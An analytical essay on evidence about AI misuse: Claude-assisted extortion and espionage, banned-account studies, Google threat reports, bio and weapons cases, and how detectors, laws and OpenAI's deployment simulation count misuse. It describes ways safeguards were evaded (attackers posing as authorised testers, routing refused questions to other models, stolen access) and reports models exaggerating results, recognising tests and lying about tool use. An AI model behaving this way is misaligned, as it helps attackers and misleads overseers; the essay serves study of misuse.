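In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless they paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude helped to break into the networks, choose what to steal, set the ransom and write the demand. Anthropic thought one person had done what would previously have taken a team.

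In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The attackers got Claude to cooperate partly by pretending to be a security firm running authorised tests. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

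Outside experts doubted that the case was as important as Anthropic suggested. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get these models to cooperate more than anyone else could. Other critics pointed out that the group used common, freely available hacking tools and that most of its attacks failed. Anthropic had also published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would have let other investigators look for the same attackers.

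The figure of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret because it depends on how one counts work. If a model runs 5,000 commands and a person makes five decisions, the model has performed 99.9% of the actions, but the attack may still depend on those five decisions. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later study by Anthropic staff, reports that the operators directed the final removal of stolen data themselves. The critics were right that Anthropic had given outsiders little to check, but they were less justified in playing down the trend, because other evidence of attacks run largely by AI appeared within a year.

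### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what most attackers do with a model, so Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The sample included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify.

They summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They also scored each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the actor's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for what the model could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm.

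The score adds its three parts, whereas risk formulas traditionally multiply them. Multiplying would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim, and Guru and colleagues wanted such a person to stand out. They acknowledge that their score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About two-thirds developed malware, and a similar share disguised code or files to avoid detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for "lateral movement", moving from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. These accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and lateral movement distinguished high-risk actors better than any other technique.

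An actor's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of its score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation), as did the number of techniques it used (0.27). The Chinese espionage group received the maximum score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk actors did. Its advantage was software that let Claude carry out one step after another without waiting for instructions.

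Some of this pattern results from how the score is calculated. The score includes potential harm, and an attacker inside a hospital's network can do more immediate harm than one who is still writing code. But the weak link with skill suggests that unskilled people can now get a model to do dangerous work, which was the original fear about ChatGPT and malware.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concluded that AI-enabled attackers were becoming more numerous and more dangerous. They acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the increase, which it could in principle explain entirely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers used Claude in each half. If Anthropic caught 20% of each group in the first half, a third of the banned accounts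 would be higher-risk. If it caught 50% of the higher-risk attackers and 20% of the others in the second half, the share would rise to 56% without any change in the attackers.

The sample is also unrepresentative because it leaves out attackers whom Anthropic missed, attackers who used other companies' models or open-weight ones, and banned users who left too little evidence to classify. A selected group of accounts cannot show how many attackers there are, so the study's claim that their number is growing needs other evidence.

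### Google's changing assessment

Google investigates break-ins at other organisations as well as misuse of its own Gemini models. In November 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first malware it had seen that queried a language model while running, for example to rewrite its own code. The group called this development "still nascent". Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, found that attackers had become more productive but that state-backed groups had not achieved breakthroughs that fundamentally changed the threat.

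Three months later, Google had found criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw the maker does not yet know about. This one contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating, both typical of a language model. These are good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group was still highly confident that AI had helped with both, though it did not think the model was Gemini.

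The criminals had planned to attack many organisations at once. Google warned the software's maker and thought the warning might have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably got in the way. The flaw was useful only to someone who already had a valid password.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a more successful operation from Google's September 2026 report. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud computing account and used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials, all in less than six hours.

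In November 2026 Google reported what it believed was the first cyberattack that AI had run without human involvement at any stage. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the system turned newly published security fixes into attacks on organisations that had not yet installed them. Data that investigators recovered pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name the group responsible. The tools were fast but left conspicuous traces, which gives defenders some chance of catching them.

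Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. On its own, the increase is weak evidence that AI is helping attackers find flaws, because August was a single month, the count includes flaws that people found without AI, and investigators may have become better at noticing attacks. Many AI-written exploits don't work. After one pair of fixes in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most were useless.

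Google's assessment changed considerably in nine months. It is more persuasive than Anthropic's 2025 cases alone because Google competes with Anthropic and drew on break-ins that involved several companies' models. But Google also sells security services, so it gains customers if organisations take the threat seriously.

### Familiar attacks at lower cost

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes very different kinds of attackers and includes the technical traces that critics had found lacking in the espionage case.

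| Attackers | Targets | Examples of what AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Ran phishing campaigns and rebuilt tools that security products had detected |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Companies including an airline and a software provider with about 200 affected customers | Did nearly all the work in the theft from the software provider |
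| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations, including government agencies | Searched for unknown flaws while the operators were away |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations, at least 14 of which the activist entered | Helped to build a search engine for opponents' personal data |

Anthropic found that none of these operations depended on an entirely new type of attack. They relied on stolen passwords, deceptive emails and unrepaired flaws, as hackers did before language models. OpenAI had found the same a year earlier, but the attacks had since become much more serious. Asking whether models provided novel capabilities was a poor way to measure the danger, because models could now supply much of the skilled labour whose scarcity had limited attackers.

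As with spam, lower costs make more attacks profitable. When one person can attack dozens of organisations at once, even a small charity or a regional shop may be worth attacking. Anthropic expects more attacks on targets that were previously marginal.

People still made the most important choices in these cases. They usually picked the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful.

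Attackers also stole other customers' access to AI models and used it to run their attacks. The activist relied entirely on stolen access for a month. Stolen access saves attackers money. It also makes their activity appear to come from an honest customer, which is another reason to expect gaps in provider threat reports.

### Biological weapons

Forecasters have feared biological weapons made with a model's help more than any cyberattack, because one successful attack could kill a very large number of people. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

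Both companies had in mind a novice with basic scientific training but not an expert's knowledge. The safeguards on Anthropic's 2025 models mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic now says those models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can't give the same assurance about its current models, and has put wider restrictions on recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.

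This threat model assumes that a lack of knowledge is an important obstacle. One reason to doubt this is that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. Practical laboratory skill and suitable materials may be harder to obtain than instructions. But a model that can explain why an experiment failed might supply part of that skill, so the cult's failure is less reassuring about future models than about textbooks.

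The five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve working scientists instead of novices. An online service gave covert access to Claude to dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not operate. One of their projects concerned changes that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the original request for help with a grant application. The service's developer later arranged for other companies' models to answer questions that Claude refused, and regained access to Claude within days of a ban.

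Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on bird flu and its adaptation to mammals. The safeguards confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that they had mainly given clerical help. In a third case, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The safeguards allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus. The other two cases concerned venoms and toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons.

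Whether these cases are misuse is debatable. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and the same research could lead to a vaccine. Anthropic has understandably withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't assess its suspicions. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are better evidence that experts will evade restrictions to get a model's help with sensitive research than that anyone is using Claude to build a biological weapon.

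### Rockets, drones and explosives

Anthropic's six cases involving conventional weapons leave less doubt about purpose.

| Location of users | What they used Claude for | Progress that Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test firing, which apparently failed |
| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulations and tests on electronic hardware |
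| China | Software for planning attacks on air defences | Twelve versions, later ones with targets in Taiwan |
| China | Plans for a defence against torpedoes | A proposal of more than 200 pages |
| Russia | Buying restricted goods through other countries | Supplier searches and purchasing documents |
| China | Research on foreign microwave weapons | Briefings intended for senior officials |

The users in the four weapons-design cases already had relevant expertise and equipment. The group in Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of a team of software engineers, with one writing code and another reviewing it. As with the cyberattacks, the model mostly reduced the need for skilled labour. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon with this help, but the group had built simulation software that would keep working without Claude.

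A lone attacker may ask a model much simpler questions. According to police, a US soldier who caused an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained information already available on the internet. The attack is a real case of misuse, but it is little evidence of whether a model could help someone kill as many people as forecasters of biological attacks fear.

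### What four years without an attack can show

No one is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with a language model's help. This is weak evidence that the danger is small, because a rare event can easily fail to happen for several years.

If such attacks occur at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the probability of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718. ChatGPT came out four years ago, so *t* is 4.

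| Assumed average frequency | Chance of no attack in four years |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 2% |
| Once in 10 years | 67% |
| Once in 50 years | 92% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 99.6% |

Four years without an attack are strong evidence against a rate of one attack a year, but they would be unsurprising whether attacks happened on average once every 50 years or once every 1,000. If each attack killed a million people, the first rate would mean an average of 20,000 deaths a year and the second 1,000.

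The same formula gives the highest rate still compatible with the record, which by the usual 95% standard is the rate that leaves a 5% chance of seeing no attack in four years. Setting e^(−4*r*) equal to 0.05 gives *r* = 0.75, or three attacks every four years. Ruling out a rate of one attack per century would take about 300 years without an attack.

Even this upper limit is too low, because it counts all four years equally, and the earlier years show only that weaker models did not lead to an attack. If only models from the last six months could help an attacker significantly, *t* is 0.5 and the upper limit is about six attacks a year.

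None of this is evidence that the risk is high, because the calculation would give the same result if the danger were imaginary. Reasons for worry have to come from other evidence, such as tests of what models can do and experiments on whether they help novices with laboratory work. Anthropic does not regard its five cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

### Telling a false forecast from an early one

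A forecast of misuse usually depends on a condition, such as a model being able to write fluently or work for hours without supervision. Once that condition is met, the forecast was early if the misuse follows as the forecaster described, and probably false if nothing follows for a long time.

The forecast about cyberattacks was mostly early. Sceptics who said in 2023 that ChatGPT had changed little were right about the models of the time. Models that could carry out long sequences of actions became widely available in 2025, and within months attackers were using them to break into networks. The forecast was also partly wrong about how attackers would use models, since malware written by beginners mattered less than agents that carried out familiar attacks.

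The forecast about biological weapons can't yet be graded, because it depends on models being capable of giving serious help, and Anthropic's own account implies that they have only recently come close. But a forecaster can always defend a failed prediction by saying that the models are not good enough yet, so the forecaster has to say beforehand which capability would be sufficient and how soon attempts should follow. Attempts are a better test than completed attacks because they should be more common. The forecast would start to look false if capable models were available for years without effective safeguards, and police and intelligence agencies still found hardly anyone trying to use them to make biological weapons.

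## 2024 to 2026: Counting misuse and forecasting it from real use

Published counts differ on which kind of misuse is most common, because each covers only the cases that one group could see. For example, journalists notice fake recordings of politicians, and model developers notice accounts that set off their detection software. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to study large random samples of conversations, which OpenAI has used to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

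### Misuse in the news

Marchal and colleagues studied 191 cases of misuse reported in the media from January 2023 to March 2024 and found that the most common goal was to influence public opinion. They recorded one main goal for each case and every tactic used.

| Main goal | Tactics recorded | Share of all tactics | Rough estimate for text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing opinion | 66 | 26.5% | 17 |
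| Profit | 51 | 20.5% | 17 |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% | 12 |
| Research and testing | 37 | 14.9% | not estimated |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% | 1 |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 1.2% | 2 |

The percentages are shares of 249 tactics, not of the 191 cases. If a fake expert publishes a fabricated article, the case involves two tactics and counts twice. Marchal and colleagues describe opinion manipulation as 27% of reported cases, but its share of the 191 cases could be higher or lower.

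The table also mixes text with pictures, voices and video. Marchal and colleagues published how often each tactic involved text and how often each goal involved each tactic, but not how often each goal involved text. The last column is therefore an estimate, based on the assumption that a tactic involves text equally often whatever the goal. For example, "scaling and amplification" means producing or spreading material in bulk. Of the 44 links between this tactic and a medium, 24 were to text. Profit-seekers used the tactic 14 times, so about 7.6 of those uses probably involved text. Adding up these estimates for all the tactics puts profit level with opinion manipulation.

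This ranking is hard to reconcile with the claim that forecasters feared propaganda and got spam instead, because even for text, profit only ties with opinion manipulation. The profit category also covers much more than spam. Eleven of its 51 tactics involved nonconsensual sexual images or videos, and it also includes people who generated legal filings to save themselves work. But opinion manipulation is also broader than covert propaganda, since it includes advertisements that political parties illustrated with AI-generated scenes of urban decay.

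Marchal and colleagues' search method probably favoured some kinds of misuse. They used software that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and added a keyword search. The keywords included "deepfake", "fake" and "manipulat-" but not "spam", "scam" or "fraud", although broad terms such as "use" and "content" would have matched many stories about these. They also gave each case the same weight, however much material it involved, so a website with thousands of machine-written articles counts the same as a single fake recording of a politician.

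The press seldom finds out that a hacker used a chatbot unless the developer announces it. Cyberattacks account for only three of the 249 tactics that Marchal and colleagues recorded, yet Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. Some of the difference is real, because models became much more useful to attackers after Marchal and colleagues stopped collecting cases. But the banned accounts can't show how common hacking is relative to other misuse, because they were all selected for cyber misuse.

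### Patterns across many accounts

A developer can see far more conversations than the press can, but too many for people to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes software that Anthropic uses to look for patterns in these conversations. A model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating what the user wanted. A program then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Analysts can browse the groups, which range from broad subjects to narrow tasks, without reading the conversations.

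Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. To test it, the researchers generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations on known subjects, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category.

Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of its Claude chatbot. Developing web and mobile applications was the largest category, at just over 10%. Writing, research and education were also common. One group of users had Claude run fantasy role-playing games, and another asked it to interpret dreams.

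When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it removes some of the privacy protections so that a few authorised employees can trace a group of conversations to the accounts involved. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Investigators concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and removed them. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a count of prohibited requests would have missed this misuse.

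Clio also found a network of accounts that used the same complicated prompt to get Claude to write sexual role-play. Other accounts were reselling access to Claude, which breaks Anthropic's rules but doesn't show what the buyers used Claude for. Tamkin and colleagues did not publish how many accounts belonged to each network, so these cases don't show which kind of misuse was most common.

In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to examine conversations about politics. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic's rules prohibited this, although campaign staff have always written such material and it need not deceive anyone. Most of the people in a count of accounts removed for election-related violations would therefore have been campaigners, though readers could mistake it for a count of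 attempts to interfere with the vote.

Clio can't show what a user intends or what happens after the user copies the text elsewhere. It finds patterns across many conversations, so it is of little use for finding one person who asks for help with an attack. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Their published results also exclude requests that businesses and developers send to Claude through Anthropic's API, although a spammer who wants to generate text in bulk has good reason to use an API, as AkiraBot's operators did when they connected their program to an OpenAI model.

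### How detectors shape the count

Most developers' counts start with software that flags suspicious conversations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company runs several classifiers at once, each built to detect a specific type of harm. A type of misuse that has no classifier may therefore never be counted, however common it is.

Existing classifiers miss some kinds of content more often than others. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, and compared the ratings with the classifiers' decisions. The ratings and decisions broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. But the classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored, extremely sexual and violent novel, and only 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also often failed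 to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

If those two groups contained equal numbers of conversations and all of them broke the rules, novels would appear almost twice as common as role-play in the classifiers' counts. To correct such a count, an analyst has to divide the number of flagged cases by the share of real cases that the detector catches. For example, 600 flagged novels at a 60% detection rate and 310 flagged role-plays at a 31% rate each imply 1,000 real cases. Developers rarely publish these rates, and they may not know them for covert misuse.

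False alarms inflate the count. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, possibly because a CV contains so much personal information. They also flagged harmless security-related programming questions and descriptions of monsters' fighting abilities in Dungeons & Dragons. The model's concern ratings, which the researchers treated as correct in this comparison, can also be wrong.

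Reports of child sexual abuse material mostly concern images, but they clearly show how detection affects counts of misuse. Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. Only 193 concerned other exploitation, such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. Software can quickly check an image against a database, but grooming takes too many forms to list in one. The 65-to-1 ratio between these counts therefore doesn't show how much more often users uploaded known images than tried to groom children.

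### Eleven million banned accounts

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans every six months.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

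The number of accounts Anthropic banned rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026. Misuse may not have risen as much, because Anthropic does not say why it banned the accounts or how many accounts it has in total. The increase may have come from many more users, better detection software or an influx of automated sign-ups, since a single spammer can use a program to open thousands of accounts.

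Anthropic's stated grounds for bans also became broader. In August, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, which lists prohibited uses. Its later report on the second half of 2025 added violations of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use Claude. A student in an unsupported country who asks for help with algebra could therefore be among the 11.4 million. Anthropic may have banned such users before it mentioned the rule, so the new wording doesn't establish that the count changed.

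Some of the additional bans were mistakes. Anthropic reversed about one in nine of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026, up from one in thirty in the previous six months. It reversed 42,000 bans in total, only 0.4% of all bans, but most banned users did not appeal. If their bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. The real number is probably lower, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but it could well exceed 42,000.

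OpenAI's figures are not comparable with these. Between 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025, it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. A network may consist of a handful of accounts or thousands, and OpenAI chooses which networks to report. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for child-safety reports and government requests for user data, but not for banned accounts.

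OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, more than eight times as many as Anthropic. This could be because OpenAI has more users, because those users upload more images, or because its software catches more of them. It may also submit several reports about the same user or item, so even a single company's report count can't be treated as a count of incidents.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish how they moderate content. The resulting figures are more standardised, but they have similar problems. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts removing an item and closing the account behind it as two actions, and counts warnings as suspensions of service. It also cautions that the figures may not be comparable between companies or years. Anthropic's equivalent report covers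 only some features of its Claude.ai service.

### Ordinary use and the missing total

Studies of ordinary use provide a total against which to compare counts of misuse. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated, privacy-preserving system to classify a sample of conversations. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. By June 2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day.

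With a total that large, even rare misuse can involve a huge number of messages. If one message in 10,000 were misuse, that would be about 260,000 a day. A provider could truthfully say that 99.99% of messages were legitimate and still have far more cases than its investigators could examine.

The study does not supply the missing rate of misuse, however, because its sample left out banned accounts, deleted conversations, and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages. OpenAI also excluded banned users from a 2026 analysis of how people's use of ChatGPT grows over time. Excluding them is sensible in a study of ordinary customers, since a few spam programs could distort the results. But threat reports describe people whom the usage studies exclude, so dividing the count in a threat report by the count in a usage study doesn't give a rate of misuse.

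Another obstacle is that many requests give no sign of their purpose, such as the scammers' requests to translate romantic messages. A better classifier can recognise a forbidden subject, but it can't identify the purpose of requests like these from their text.

Providers' counts exclude open-weight models, which matters most when tracking changes in misuse over time. If a developer bans a thousand spammers and records less misuse in the following months, the spammers may have given up or moved to a model that nobody monitors.

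### What incident-reporting laws would count

New laws will give governments some information that companies could previously keep to themselves, but little of it will concern common misuse because the laws are aimed at catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require such reports within 72 hours.

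SB 53 covers harm from catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A model must have contributed in certain ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law also covers deaths and injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

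A romance scam or a content farm would fall far below these thresholds. On the public evidence, the case of the criminal who used Claude to extort money from at least 17 organisations would too, as would the Russian operation that prompted a school event in Peru. Legislators wrote these laws with disasters in mind, so the high thresholds aren't a fault, but they mean that a year without any reports under SB 53 would be compatible with any amount of spam, fraud or propaganda.

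The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is somewhat broader. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, summarised the code's requirements in late 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter must track serious incidents and report them within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Each report must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the model's part in it. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases. This should turn up cases that developers would have missed, but it will also skew the records towards the dramatic cases that the press prefers to cover.

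China has the most direct requirement to report misuse. Its 2023 rules require providers of generative AI to report users' misuse to the authorities and remove unlawful content. Chinese law also prohibits some political speech, so a total based on these reports would combine fraud with criticism of the government. The reports go to officials, so outsiders cannot use them to count misuse unless the government publishes the results.

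Voluntary reporting of misuse remains uneven. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed the major developers, OpenAI and Anthropic had published several accounts of misuse. Meta had published reports about its social networks but none about its most advanced AI models, and xAI had not said whether it would publish any. Counting published cases by company would therefore show most misuse at the companies that disclosed the most.

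Marchal and colleagues suggest copying an American aviation system in which airlines and others pool safety information without identifying the source. An AI version could give researchers data on minor and failed misuse as well as disasters. It would need agreed definitions, because companies can't usefully combine their figures if one counts each account as an "incident", another each network and another each conversation.

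### Forecasting from old conversations

A random sample avoids some of these problems, because investigators don't choose conversations for being suspicious. In July 2026 OpenAI published a forecasting method that starts with such a sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards what came afterwards.
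2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. Software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI is not yet tracking.
4. Another model grades each reply according to fixed instructions for every category of misbehaviour. If it finds 25 hateful replies per 100,000, that rate becomes the forecast. The researchers record it and stop making changes.
5. After the release, they use the same instructions to grade the new model's replies to real users, and compare the results with the forecast.

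Safety tests usually use prompts that are unusually difficult or written to provoke a bad answer. They can show that a model is capable of a harmful reply, but not how often it will give one to ordinary users. Models also tend to recognise tests, and may behave differently when they do. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

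Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million real conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, tracking 20 categories of misbehaviour. Because they knew the total, they could calculate rates, which threat reports lack. In every 100,000 replies to real users, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content about 110 times and harassment 63 times. It helped with non-violent crimes 11 times and produced extremist content about five times.

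These rates exclude refused requests, so they don't show which kinds of misuse people attempt most often with ChatGPT. A common kind that the safeguards usually block may have a lower rate than a rare one they miss. Nine of the 20 categories concern faults in the model, such as inventing facts or lying about its use of tools. None of the 20 covers spam, content farming or covert political influence, so the study can't show whether propaganda or spam is more common.

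### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first checked whether the simulation could predict if a problem would become more or less common. They compared it with an older OpenAI test of real prompts that had previously caused models to misbehave, covering nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the older test in 54%.

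Those percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 for the older test. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the older test seven. The older test's inability to detect any change in extremism is a real weakness, but the simulation's advantage is less certain than the percentages suggest.

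Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

| Replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
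| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation almost exactly predicted a large rise in lying about tools and a fall in help with violent wrongdoing. It came closer than the simple forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a forecast more the less probable it made the observed result.

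The simulation did much better when the rates changed. It had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is encouraging, since a developer most needs a warning when a new model behaves differently. However, the developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, and so doesn't know when to trust the simulation.

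The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. This is a fault in the model rather than misuse by its users. The real rate was 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. To test this, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users in the simulated setting, and the rates still differed from the real ones. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

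The researchers registered their first predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and, on 20 April, registered the forecasts that they published. This was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made the simulation look less impressive. They disclosed all of this, which makes their forecasts easier to judge than any of the earlier predictions about propaganda.

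### New users and harm outside the chat

Deployment simulation forecasts how a new model will reply to people who already use the old one. This is much narrower than forecasting how people will misuse the new model. For example, it misses people who start using ChatGPT because the new model can finally do what they want, since they have no earlier conversations to sample.

A Chinese studio ran thousands of romantic personas on Claude for an app whose users were paying under false pretences. Replaying older conversations could not have revealed the scheme before the studio became a customer. Even afterwards, a grader that assessed one reply at a time would probably have missed it, because no single conversation showed that users were being deceived.

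The main analysis by Williams and colleagues also excluded businesses, the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They described their results as most representative of the remaining conversations. People with something to hide may be more likely to choose the excluded options, though nobody has published evidence on how much more likely.

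The method also works poorly for rare disasters. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and then correcting for the bias, but this would not help with dangers that come from new abilities. Conversations with a model that can only chat provide little evidence of what people will request from one that can work alone for hours.

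Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with about 50% for guessing. An independent group could use WildChat to estimate how an open-weight model would answer ordinary people, but not who would download the model or what they would do after removing its safeguards.

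## Why the forecasts missed

The forecasts went wrong in different ways. The misuses that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 came years later, with much better models. OpenAI's limit on the length of GPT-3's output did little to reduce violations. Many people expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections, but researchers found no sign that it had changed a result. Serious cyberattacks run largely by AI came more than seven years after Brundage and colleagues warned about automated hacking.

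Six explanations could account for these misses. Most are faults in the forecasters' methods, but one is an error by their readers, and another is that the warnings helped prevent the misuse they described.

### The memory of 2016

Forecasters may have based their predictions on a vivid event, Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 US presidential election. Brundage and colleagues held their workshop in February 2017, three months after the vote, and their report mentions both the bots that tried to sway voters and the hacking of Hillary Clinton's campaign. Goldstein and colleagues note that research on influence operations grew dramatically after the Russian interference. By 2019, a company that wanted advice on misuse could easily find experts with detailed case studies of fake accounts.

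The limit on GPT-3's output is the clearest case of reasoning from the past, because OpenAI said that earlier influence operations had inspired it. However, OpenAI was worried about long misleading texts, whereas much of Russia's 2016 campaign consisted of short posts on Facebook and Twitter. The limit would have been a more sensible response to other Russian operations that had invented journalists to submit long articles to real publications. If OpenAI had followed the example of the 2016 campaign more closely, it might have recognised sooner that short posts could be the greater risk.

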